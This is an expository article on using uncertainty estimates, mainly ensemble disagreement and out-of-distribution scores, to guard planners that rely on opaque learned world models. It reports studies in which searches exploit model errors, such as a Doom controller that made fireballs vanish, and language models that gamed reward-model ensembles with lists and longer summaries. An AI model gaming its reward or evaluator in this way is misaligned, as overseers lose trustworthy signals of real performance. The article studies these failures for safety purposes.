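# Uncertainty estimates as a safeguard when planning with opaque world models

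## Planning with a model that cannot be read

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given its present state and an action. Engineers use world models in robotics, automated driving and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), because a machine with a good predictor can compare courses of action before it moves. A planner is an algorithm that searches for the actions whose predicted outcome scores best. Most current world models are neural networks and are opaque, meaning that engineers can read their predictions but not the reasons for them. A common safeguard is to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and let the planner rely on the model only where that estimate is low.

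The idea of a world model is older than current networks. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace it to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions.

### A robot and a door

Suppose a robot has to get from one room to another through the only door in the wall between them. Let s stand for the present situation, a for an action (here a small movement) and s′ for the situation that follows. A world model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next situation given the present one and the action. If the robot is in front of the doorway and moves forward, the model should assign most of the probability to situations in which the robot stands in the doorway. If the robot faces the wall and tries to move forward, the model should assign the probability to situations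 in which the robot has stayed where it was.

A robot with a camera gets images rather than s itself, so most systems first encode the images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on TwoRoom, a simulated version of the door task in which a dot has to reach a target in the other room. One network, the encoder, compresses each camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a vector of 192 numbers. This vector is the latent state, z, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of its numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes z and an action and estimates the next z. Training adjusted both networks together so that the predicted vector would match the encoding of the actual next frame, with an extra term to stop the encoder from mapping every image to the same point.

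The latent state need not match the physical situation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a learned summary of what the agent has observed, adequate for only some questions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it.

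To look more than one step ahead, the system chains its predictions into a sequence called a rollout. It encodes the current image as z₁, predicts ẑ₂ from z₁ and the first action, then predicts ẑ₃ from ẑ₂ and the second action, and so on. Only z₁ comes from a camera image, so an error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

The source of the training data matters as much as the networks. Maes and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of TwoRoom, averaging 92 steps, using a simple noisy rule that steered the dot straight to the door and then straight to the target. These episodes contain many passages through the door and presumably few attempts to push through the wall.

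### One planning step

With the model trained, the planner needs a goal and a way to score predicted outcomes. In *LeWorldModel* the goal is an image of the desired situation, which the encoder turns into a vector z_g. The cost of a plan is the squared distance between z_g and the last latent state of the plan's rollout. To find a plan with low cost, Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling:

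1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
4. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites, so that the next samples cluster around what scored well.
5. Repeat, in TwoRoom for 10 rounds, and take the final mean as the plan.

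Each sequence covers five model steps, or 25 simulation time steps, because the model treats five consecutive actions as one block. A single decision involves predicting the outcomes of 3,000 sequences, none of which the robot has tried.

Model predictive control repeats this search as the robot acts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that searches for a good action sequence, executes only the first action, observes the result and searches again from there. The planner in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026), a system for mobile robots, does this at every step. Maes and colleagues instead execute the whole five-step plan before they replan. Replanning limits the error that builds up over long rollouts, because a new observation regularly replaces the accumulated predictions. It helps much less when the model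 itself is wrong. If the model predicts that the robot can pass through the wall, and the robot bumps into it and stops, the next search starts from nearly the same image with the same model and may well return the same plan.

The score can mislead even when the predictions are right. Two points on opposite sides of the wall can be close on the map even though walking between them requires a long detour. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, for the world models tested on TwoRoom, distance in latent space did not capture the distance to the goal. Most planners came close to full success when they used a learned estimate of how much travel remained instead.

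### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner searches for plans that its model predicts will go well, either because they are good or because the model is wrong about them. The second case is called model exploitation. An adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will succeed but that fails when executed.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*. In their task, taken from the video game Doom, the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on 10,000 recorded runs of a player acting at random. The model predicted the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary search to tune the 1,088 parameters of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the model, without using the real game.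 This search is over controller parameters, while the cross-entropy method searches over action sequences, but both seek the highest score under the model.

In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the monsters in the model from ever firing in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish, which can't happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a search easily finds an adversarial policy, one that scores well in the model and badly in the real game. They said this usually happens because the policy leads into situations far from the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

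They then trained a controller at each of several values of the temperature τ, which sets how much randomness the model adds when it draws the next state.

| Temperature τ | Mean score in the learned model | Mean score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player acting at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Someone who saw only the middle column would have picked one of them. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the result at τ = 0.10 to a model in which monsters fail to shoot whatever the player does, so the search did not have to find that error. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation. More randomness made such exploits harder to find, but too much made the task too hard to learn.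 Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game. They also remarked that models with uncertainty estimates ease the problem without fully solving it.

The problem has persisted in newer systems, though not equally for every planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that improve a plan by gradient descent, computing how the predicted loss changes with each action and adjusting the actions to reduce it. The researchers measured how far each plan's loss after execution in a simulator exceeded its loss in the model. On 50 unseen trajectories of a maze task, this gap grew during optimisation because the predicted loss fell and the loss in the simulator did not. The cross-entropy method produced practically no gap on the same task. The comparison shows that a model can be safe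 to search with one method and unsafe with another, although one simple maze does not establish that the cross-entropy method is safe in general.

### What a reader of the model would check

An engineer who could read the model might find such mistakes before the planner did. This would require an interpretable model, and researchers define interpretability in several ways. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency, an understanding of the mechanism by which a model works, from explanations constructed after the fact. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) offers physicists a definition based on a model's form, in which the components have a meaning and a scientist can analyse the computations as basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits. An equation of motion meets this definition because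 each symbol stands for a mass, a force or a position, and a reader can work out what happens when one of them changes.

In the door case, an engineer would first check whether the latent state contains the positions of the robot, the wall and the door, then whether the predictor uses them, and then why it predicts that the robot will pass through the doorway. The model may predict this because there is a gap in the wall, or merely because every recorded robot crossed at that spot in the image. Both kinds of model would do equally well on the recordings, but their predictions would differ if someone moved the door.

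*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that compact latent rollouts take little compute to search but are hard to audit, because the latent state may keep what the training objective needs and discard the geometric or physical variables a person would use to judge a prediction. Researchers can recover some of this content with a probe, a small model trained to read a named quantity out of the latent state. In TwoRoom, Maes and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996. Yet their model reached its targets less often than a rival, PLDM, whose latent state gave the same correlation. They infer that the shortfall comes from something other than the latent state, perhaps the predictor or the planning procedure.

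That result covers only the first check. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a probe can decode a quantity that the model does not use to compute the next state. According to *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), good predictions do not ensure that the latent state corresponds to the physical or causal state of the system either. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) goes further and concludes that models trained with current objectives fail to learn faithful dynamics.

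### Uncertainty in place of understanding

Engineers can use an uncertainty estimate, a number that comes with each prediction, without knowing why the model makes that prediction. Deciding what the number should measure is harder.

Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a word. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data does not reduce it. Before a toss, even the best model of the coin can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who does not speak Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but could find out from a dictionary. For the robot, a wheel that slips now and then on a smooth floor is a source of aleatoric uncertainty.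 Uncertainty about whether a thin partition would give way is epistemic when no recording shows a robot touching it. A planner can leave a wider margin for slips, but it should stay away from the partition until somebody has tested it.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping classes of data can become separable once the learner receives one more measurement. Similarly, a slip that looks random to a robot with only a camera may be predictable to one that can also sense moisture.

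A standard formula makes the split exact. Let Y be the outcome in question, D the training data and J the unknown fact about the world on which Y depends. Then, averaged over possible data sets,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if we knew J. The second term, the mutual information, is the epistemic part, which knowing J would remove.

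More data does not always shrink the second term, although many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data reduces. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can conflict with the formula. In its construction, all training examples come from one place, where the hidden fact J has no effect, while the prediction concerns another place, where J decides the outcome. The epistemic term stays at one full bit however many examples the learner collects, but a single observation from the second place brings it to zero. Likewise, more recordings of robots heading for the door would not show whether the partition would hold, but pushing it once would.

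Researchers also disagree on what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two models, which contradict each other with complete certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining. Other researchers base it on how well the training data supports the prediction.

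That last view depends on training support, the region of states and actions that the training data covers. A robot can leave this region in two ways. The first is distribution shift, where the conditions in use differ from those in the data, for example because somebody has moved the door or repainted the wall. The second is that the planner may propose movements that no recording contains, even though the room hasn't changed.

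### The proposal and its three conditions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many practical systems already apply an uncertainty threshold or cut a rollout short when several models trained for the same task disagree too much. The stronger proposal examined here is that a low-uncertainty signal can justify acting on the predictions of a model that nobody can read. This holds only if the signal meets three conditions.

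1. **It must rise where the model is wrong.** If the model predicts that the robot will pass through the wall, the uncertainty attached to that prediction has to be higher than the uncertainty attached to a correct prediction of passage through the door.
2. **It must still do so on the plans that the planner selects.** In the TwoRoom set-up the robot executes one plan, the product of a search through 3,000 candidates for low predicted cost. A signal that works on recorded or randomly drawn plans has passed a test on a different population.
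3. **It must track the errors and outcomes that matter.** A wrong prediction about the colour of the far wall is harmless, while an error of a few centimetres about the door frame can mean a collision. A plan may also end in damage that the model predicts correctly.

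## Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, and ensemble disagreement is the spread among their predictions. This spread is a common proxy for epistemic uncertainty. If several world models make the same prediction for an action, an engineer may infer that the training data was sufficient to determine the answer. If their predictions differ, the data was presumably consistent with more than one answer.

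### Splitting the variance

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains M networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Often each network also gets its own bootstrap resample, a data set of N transitions drawn with replacement from the N recorded ones. Each resample omits any given recorded transition with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%.

For a state s and action a, member m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for each coordinate y of the next state. Training minimises the sum, over the recorded transitions, of

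(y − μ_m)² / σ_m² + log σ_m².

A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second. Where data is plentiful, the sum is smallest when μ_m is the average outcome and σ_m² is the mean squared deviation from that average, so the predicted variance reflects the scatter in the recordings.

To combine the members, treat each as equally likely to be right. Under member m the mean of y² is σ_m² + μ_m². Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives the total variance:

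Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)².

The first term, the average predicted variance, estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the variance of the means, estimates epistemic uncertainty. This decomposition has the same form as the earlier entropy formula, with variance in place of entropy and the choice of ensemble member in place of the unknown fact J.

The members should agree on the mean for the robot whose wheel slips now and then, and each should predict a sizeable variance. For the partition that no robot has touched, one member may predict with near certainty that it gives way and another that it holds, which puts nearly all the variance in the second term. But the second term covers only the M trained networks, and many others may fit the data equally well and predict something else.

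### PETS

The planner that set the pattern is PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks of the kind just described, each on its own bootstrap resample. PETS then plans as follows:

1. Draw candidate action sequences with the cross-entropy method.
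2. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the current state, known as particles, and assign each particle to a member.
3. Move each particle forward by drawing its next state from its member's predicted distribution, and repeat to the end of the sequence.
4. Score the sequence by its total reward, averaged over the particles.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence, record what happens and plan again. Retrain the ensemble after each trial.

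In one variant, each particle uses the same ensemble member for the whole rollout, so the variance can also be split for whole predicted trajectories. The spread among one member's particles reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread among the members' averages reflects epistemic uncertainty.

PETS scores a plan by the average reward its ensemble members predict, with no penalty for disagreement. Suppose three of five members predict a reward of 10 for a plan and the other two predict 0. The plan scores 6 and beats a plan for which all five predict 5. Later planners subtract a penalty for disagreement.

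On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading method without a world model and 125 times fewer than another. Chua and colleagues also compared four kinds of model. Ensembles of networks that predict a variance performed best, followed by a single such network, then an ensemble of networks that predict only a point estimate, and finally a single network that predicts only a point estimate. Much of the benefit therefore came from modelling noise, since a single network that predicted a variance outperformed an ensemble that did not.

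These experiments measured how well the robot learned, not whether low disagreement indicates a correct prediction. PETS can also recover from mistakes because a failed plan becomes training data for the next trial, but a robot that relies on a fixed model cannot correct itself this way. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance, the first term of the split, takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data, which can disrupt planning.

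### Disagreement in latent space

Training five complete world models on camera images is expensive. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a single world model and added an ensemble of five small networks. Their method, Plan2Explore, gives each small network the current latent state and an action. The network predicts the features that the encoder will extract from the next image, a simpler target than the full latent state, which also carries a memory of earlier images. With K networks whose predictions μ_k have the average μ′, the disagreement is

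D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μ_k − μ′)².

This is the epistemic term again, with K − 1 in place of K. There is no aleatoric term because the small networks predict only a mean, and their variance is fixed. They train on squared error, so with enough data they should all predict the same average outcome, and their disagreement should fall to zero even where the environment is random.

Sekar and colleagues connect D to information gain, which is how much the next observation would reveal about the true dynamics. This is the mutual information in the earlier entropy formula. When the variance is fixed, the members' average entropy is constant, so information gain varies only with the entropy of the combined prediction, which grows as the means move apart. That entropy has no convenient formula, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the means instead.

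Their agent seeks out disagreement to collect informative data, whereas a cautious planner would avoid it. On 20 simulated control tasks, an agent that explored this way without rewards almost matched one that received rewards throughout training. Disagreement was evidently a useful guide to unfamiliar situations, at least in an environment the agent could keep sampling.

The small networks share one encoder, which limits how their predictions can differ. If the latent state has lost the location of a hidden obstacle, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, all five networks receive the same incomplete vector, and differences among their weights cannot recover the location.

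### Substitutes for an ensemble

With Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer runs one trained network many times for each prediction, switching off a different random subset of its units on each run, and takes the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks, but every run uses weights from the same training. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines dropout with the trajectory sampling of PETS. When *RADMI* (2026) compared uncertainty estimates for models that label each pixel of an image, ensemble disagreement tracked the errors more closely than dropout did.

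Jensen-Rényi divergence is another way to measure disagreement within an ensemble. Unlike the variance of the members' means, it accounts for the uncertainty in each member's prediction. If two members predict means of 0 and 1, the variance of the means is the same whether each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 10, although the predictions are nearly the same in the second case. Jensen-Rényi divergence is the Rényi entropy of the combined prediction minus the members' average Rényi entropy. For Gaussian predictions, the order-2 version has an exact formula, whereas the Shannon entropy of the combined prediction does not. In this example, the order-2 divergence is one bit when the standard deviation is 0.1 and about 0.002 bits when it is 10.

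A third substitute uses random noise to generate several predictions from one model. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) extends LeWorldModel, which predicts one future for each plan, by giving the predictor a noise vector as an extra input, so that different noise produces different futures. The method draws N noise vectors, treats the resulting predictions as an ensemble and averages their variance over the latent dimensions. This average is meant to be large when, say, a robot is looking for a fridge that is out of view and could be to its left or its right.

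All N outputs come from one set of weights, however. If the fridge was on the right in every training kitchen, the samples would presumably all put it there. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, use noise and an ensemble together, which separates the two kinds of spread. With k for the member and z for the noise, they write the total variance as

σ² = Var_k[E_z(prediction)] + E_k[Var_z(prediction)].

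The variance across ensemble members is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the variance across noise is the aleatoric part. Feng and colleagues measure only the aleatoric part under this division, though looking around the kitchen would reduce it. A planner can use their measure to decide where to look, but not to check whether the model has learned the right futures.

### Five members on a patch of ice

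Suppose a robot switches off its motor and coasts to a stop. The five members of an ensemble predict stopping distances of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 metres. The mean is 1.0, the squared deviations add up to 0.02, and the variance is 0.02/5 = 0.004. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.063 metres, so a planner that accepts any prediction with a standard deviation below 0.1 metres would accept this one.

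But the floor is icy and the robot stops at 1.5 metres. The error of 0.5 metres is about eight standard deviations. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K, as Plan2Explore does, raises the standard deviation to 0.071, and the error is then about seven standard deviations. If each member also predicts a standard deviation of 0.05 for ordinary variation, the total variance is 0.0025 + 0.004 = 0.0065, and the error is still more than six standard deviations.

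The members agree because no recording contains ice. If the data included a few icy runs, the resamples would contain different numbers of them, and the members might predict 1.0, 1.4, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.1. The standard deviation would then be 0.21, and the planner would reject the prediction. Disagreement can thus reveal that data is scarce, but resampling cannot add a kind of event that nobody recorded.

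A little algebra shows what is missing. Write each prediction as

μ_m = y + b + e_m,

where y is the true outcome, b is an error that all members share and e_m is the member's own error. On the ice b is −0.5, and the e_m are 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. Computing the disagreement involves subtracting the average prediction from each μ_m, and b cancels. However large the shared error is, it has no effect on the disagreement.

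Over many predictions, the damage depends on the correlation ρ between the members' errors. Assume that b and the e_m average zero and vary independently. The typical error of the ensemble's mean, divided by the typical disagreement, is then

√[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) / (1 − ρ)].

With five members, the ratio of error to disagreement is 0.45 when the members' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), so disagreement overstates the error. The ratio is 1.1 when ρ is 0.5 and 3.0 when ρ is 0.9. An engineer who measured ρ on ordinary floors could correct for it there, but ρ may be much higher on ice.

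*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines average wrong agreement, a direct measure of the mistakes that classifiers in an ensemble share. It is the fraction of pairwise comparisons in which two members give the same wrong label. In the paper's example, five models label three samples, and comparing each pair of models on each sample gives 30 comparisons. The two models agree on a wrong label in 12 of them, so average wrong agreement is 0.4.

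### What the members share

Ensemble members usually share training data and architecture, and often pretraining (earlier training on a large general data set). Any of these can cause members to make the same error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that neither an ensemble nor dropout compares a new input with the training inputs. Both flag an unfamiliar input only if their predictions happen to diverge on it.

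The effect of pretraining was visible in an earlier generation of language models. A reward model scores a text by how much people are likely to prefer it, and developers train a language model to produce texts with high scores. The language model can exploit errors in the reward model, much as a planner exploits errors in a world model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent this. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

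The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but they differed when the researchers used them to pick the best of several generated texts. On two tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different texts out of 16 more than half the time. Two models from the same pretraining run were more likely to both score the chosen text too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

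| Reward model used for the choice | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining, different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

Even the more diverse ensemble did not stop the exploitation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against it, the assistant came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The individual ensemble members rewarded these habits too, so averaging their scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training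 data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suggest that dropout may have the same weakness.

Researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design, similar to Plan2Explore's, in which several output layers share a single network. It also cites a comparison in which members that each had their own small trainable adapters were less prone to exploitation than members that differed only in a linear output layer.

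More recent measurements of shared error also come mostly from language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) has the measurement closest to an ordinary ensemble. It compared two language-model judges trained the same way from the same base model with different seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed raised the effective size of the ensemble by only 0.11.

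Using models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Among the 17 models in *Hidden Clones* (2026), which answer questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 across families, making the 17 equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

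The causes are less clear than the correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more error when they had common characteristics, and also when they were more accurate. If more accurate world models also shared more error, improving every member of an ensemble could make the remaining mistakes harder to detect. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found no clear increase in correlation within model families. The shared error was tied to the question, since subtracting the average error for each question and run left errors that were almost uncorrelated, much like the split into b and e_m above. The paper lists similar training text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, and its audit suggests that mistakes in the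 key are not the main one.

None of these figures transfers directly to a robot. A multiple-choice question has few wrong answers to choose from, and some questions are hard for every model, both of which raise the correlation between models' errors. Still, the results show that separate training runs can share much of their error, so an engineer has to measure an ensemble's independence rather than assume it.

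### Can a network learn to report its own uncertainty?

Another approach trains a single network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. For a coin, the network would output a distribution Q over the possible values of θ, the probability of heads. A wider Q would indicate greater uncertainty about θ. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that the usual training methods do not produce a Q that faithfully represents epistemic uncertainty.

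The argument is that coin tosses provide evidence about θ, the probability of heads, and a suitable loss is smallest on average when the predicted θ is the true one. Q, the learner's distribution over θ, has no true version to match because it describes the learner's state of knowledge. Several methods therefore draw θ from Q and minimise the average loss against the observed tosses. The standard losses are convex, so a single prediction at the mean of Q does at least as well as predictions scattered around it, and training pushes Q towards a single point. After one head and one tail, the best Q already assigns complete certainty to θ = 1/2, as it would after a million of each.

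Other methods add a penalty, with weight λ, that keeps Q wide. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, Q still collapses to a point, and if λ is too large, Q doesn't converge to the true θ even with unlimited data. They also simulated two coins and measured the entropy of the best Q on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance).

| λ | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | Coin with 5% heads, 10 tosses | Coin with 5% heads, 100,000 tosses |
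|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 1.58 | 7.52 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 3.22 | 8.85 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.87 | 9.91 | 4.85 |

For the larger values of λ, the reported uncertainty falls as the tosses accumulate. But after 100,000 tosses of the same fair coin, it can be anything from 0 to 4.87, depending on the λ the engineer chose. The proofs do not rule out a range of intermediate λ values that might avoid both failures, although Bengs and colleagues expect tighter proofs to narrow that range.

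These theorems do not apply to an ordinary ensemble, so they do not show that ensemble disagreement is meaningless. Each member of PETS is trained to predict recorded outcomes. The members disagree because they start from different weights and train on different resamples of the data, and no loss pushes that disagreement towards zero in the way that training narrows Q.

Bengs and colleagues' more general point does apply here. Epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth in the data and depends on the learner's assumptions, such as how flexible a model it may fit. An engineer who changes the architecture, the resampling or the range of starting weights can change the disagreement without changing accuracy on held-out data. The members' training includes no check that a disagreement of 0.063 metres corresponds to an error of about that size. An engineer can check this only by comparing disagreement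 with actual errors under conditions like those the robot will meet.

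## Out-of-distribution scores and calibrated thresholds

Unlike ensemble disagreement, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score compares an input with the training data and is meant to be high when the input is unlike that data. A planner that relies on either measure needs a threshold above which it rejects a prediction. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out data and, under certain conditions, guarantees an average error rate.

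### Four ways to score an input

For a world model, the input x usually combines the current latent state and the proposed action in one vector. The simplest score is the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from x to the k-th closest training vector. Setting k above 1 prevents a single stray recording from making nearby inputs look familiar. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it needs the stored training vectors at run time, and the distances depend on how the encoder scales its features.

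Mahalanobis distance summarises the training data by its mean m and its covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)].

Suppose the features are motor power and speed, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A robot at power 2 and speed 2 scores 2.1, while a robot at power 2 and speed −2 scores 8.9, although both are 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance. The score is therefore high for a robot that uses a lot of power but hardly moves, perhaps because it is pushing against a wall. But one mean and one covariance matrix can describe only a single cluster of data. If the features were the robot's position and the recordings came from two rooms, the mean might lie inside the wall between them, and the score would then be lowest where no robot has been.

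Generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data, can capture more complicated shapes. Many assign each input a probability density p(x), also called its likelihood, and the score is −log p(x).

Reconstruction error requires two networks, one that compresses x into a shorter code and one that rebuilds it from the code as x̂. The score is ‖x − x̂‖². The networks are trained only on familiar inputs, so they should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, though they may still rebuild very simple ones well.

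Engineers also have to decide which vector to score. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn against scoring only the predicted latent state. In their example, the world model of a simulated car was trained without recordings of the car entering a certain hazard zone. When they rolled out actions that took the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe, familiar position, so a score applied to that prediction would be low. They therefore score the transition, meaning the current latent state together with the action.

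Researchers usually grade a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly drawn familiar one, with ties counting as half. Measuring it requires a sample of unfamiliar inputs, and the result applies only to inputs of that kind. A high AUROC also does not show that the score tracks the model's errors. If somebody repaints the wall, the score may rise even though the model still predicts the robot's movements correctly. The model can also be wrong about a familiar situation, for example because the network is too small to fit it.

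### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood is unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution images, even though it looks like the most principled of these scores. In theory, a model that fits its training data well should assign little density to other inputs, because total probability must be 1.

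They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

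| Training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. The gap between house numbers and new CIFAR-10 images was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A planner that rejected low-likelihood images would reject familiar images before house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

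To find the cause, they examined the formula Glow uses. Glow transforms each image x into a vector z = f(x) with a simple known distribution, and

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|,

where the last term accounts for how much f stretches the space around x. House numbers did slightly worse than CIFAR-10 on the p(z) term, as one would hope, but much better on the stretching term. That term was not the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when the researchers forced the stretching to be the same for every image. For this restricted model, they traced the difference to the mean and variance of the two data sets and the curvature of the model's density. Roughly, images that vary less around a similar average fall where the density is highest.

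Glow never generates images of house numbers, which seems to conflict with the high likelihood it assigns them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) resolves this by distinguishing density from probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over an interval of length 1 and the other 0.1% evenly over an interval of length 0.0001. The density is about 1 in the long interval and 10 in the short one, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the short one. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images occupy regions like the short interval, where the model's distribution is thin in many directions. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the distribution extends around an image. They treat an image as unfamiliar if it has high likelihood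 but low intrinsic dimension. In their tests, this method matched or beat the best existing results for the same kinds of generative model.

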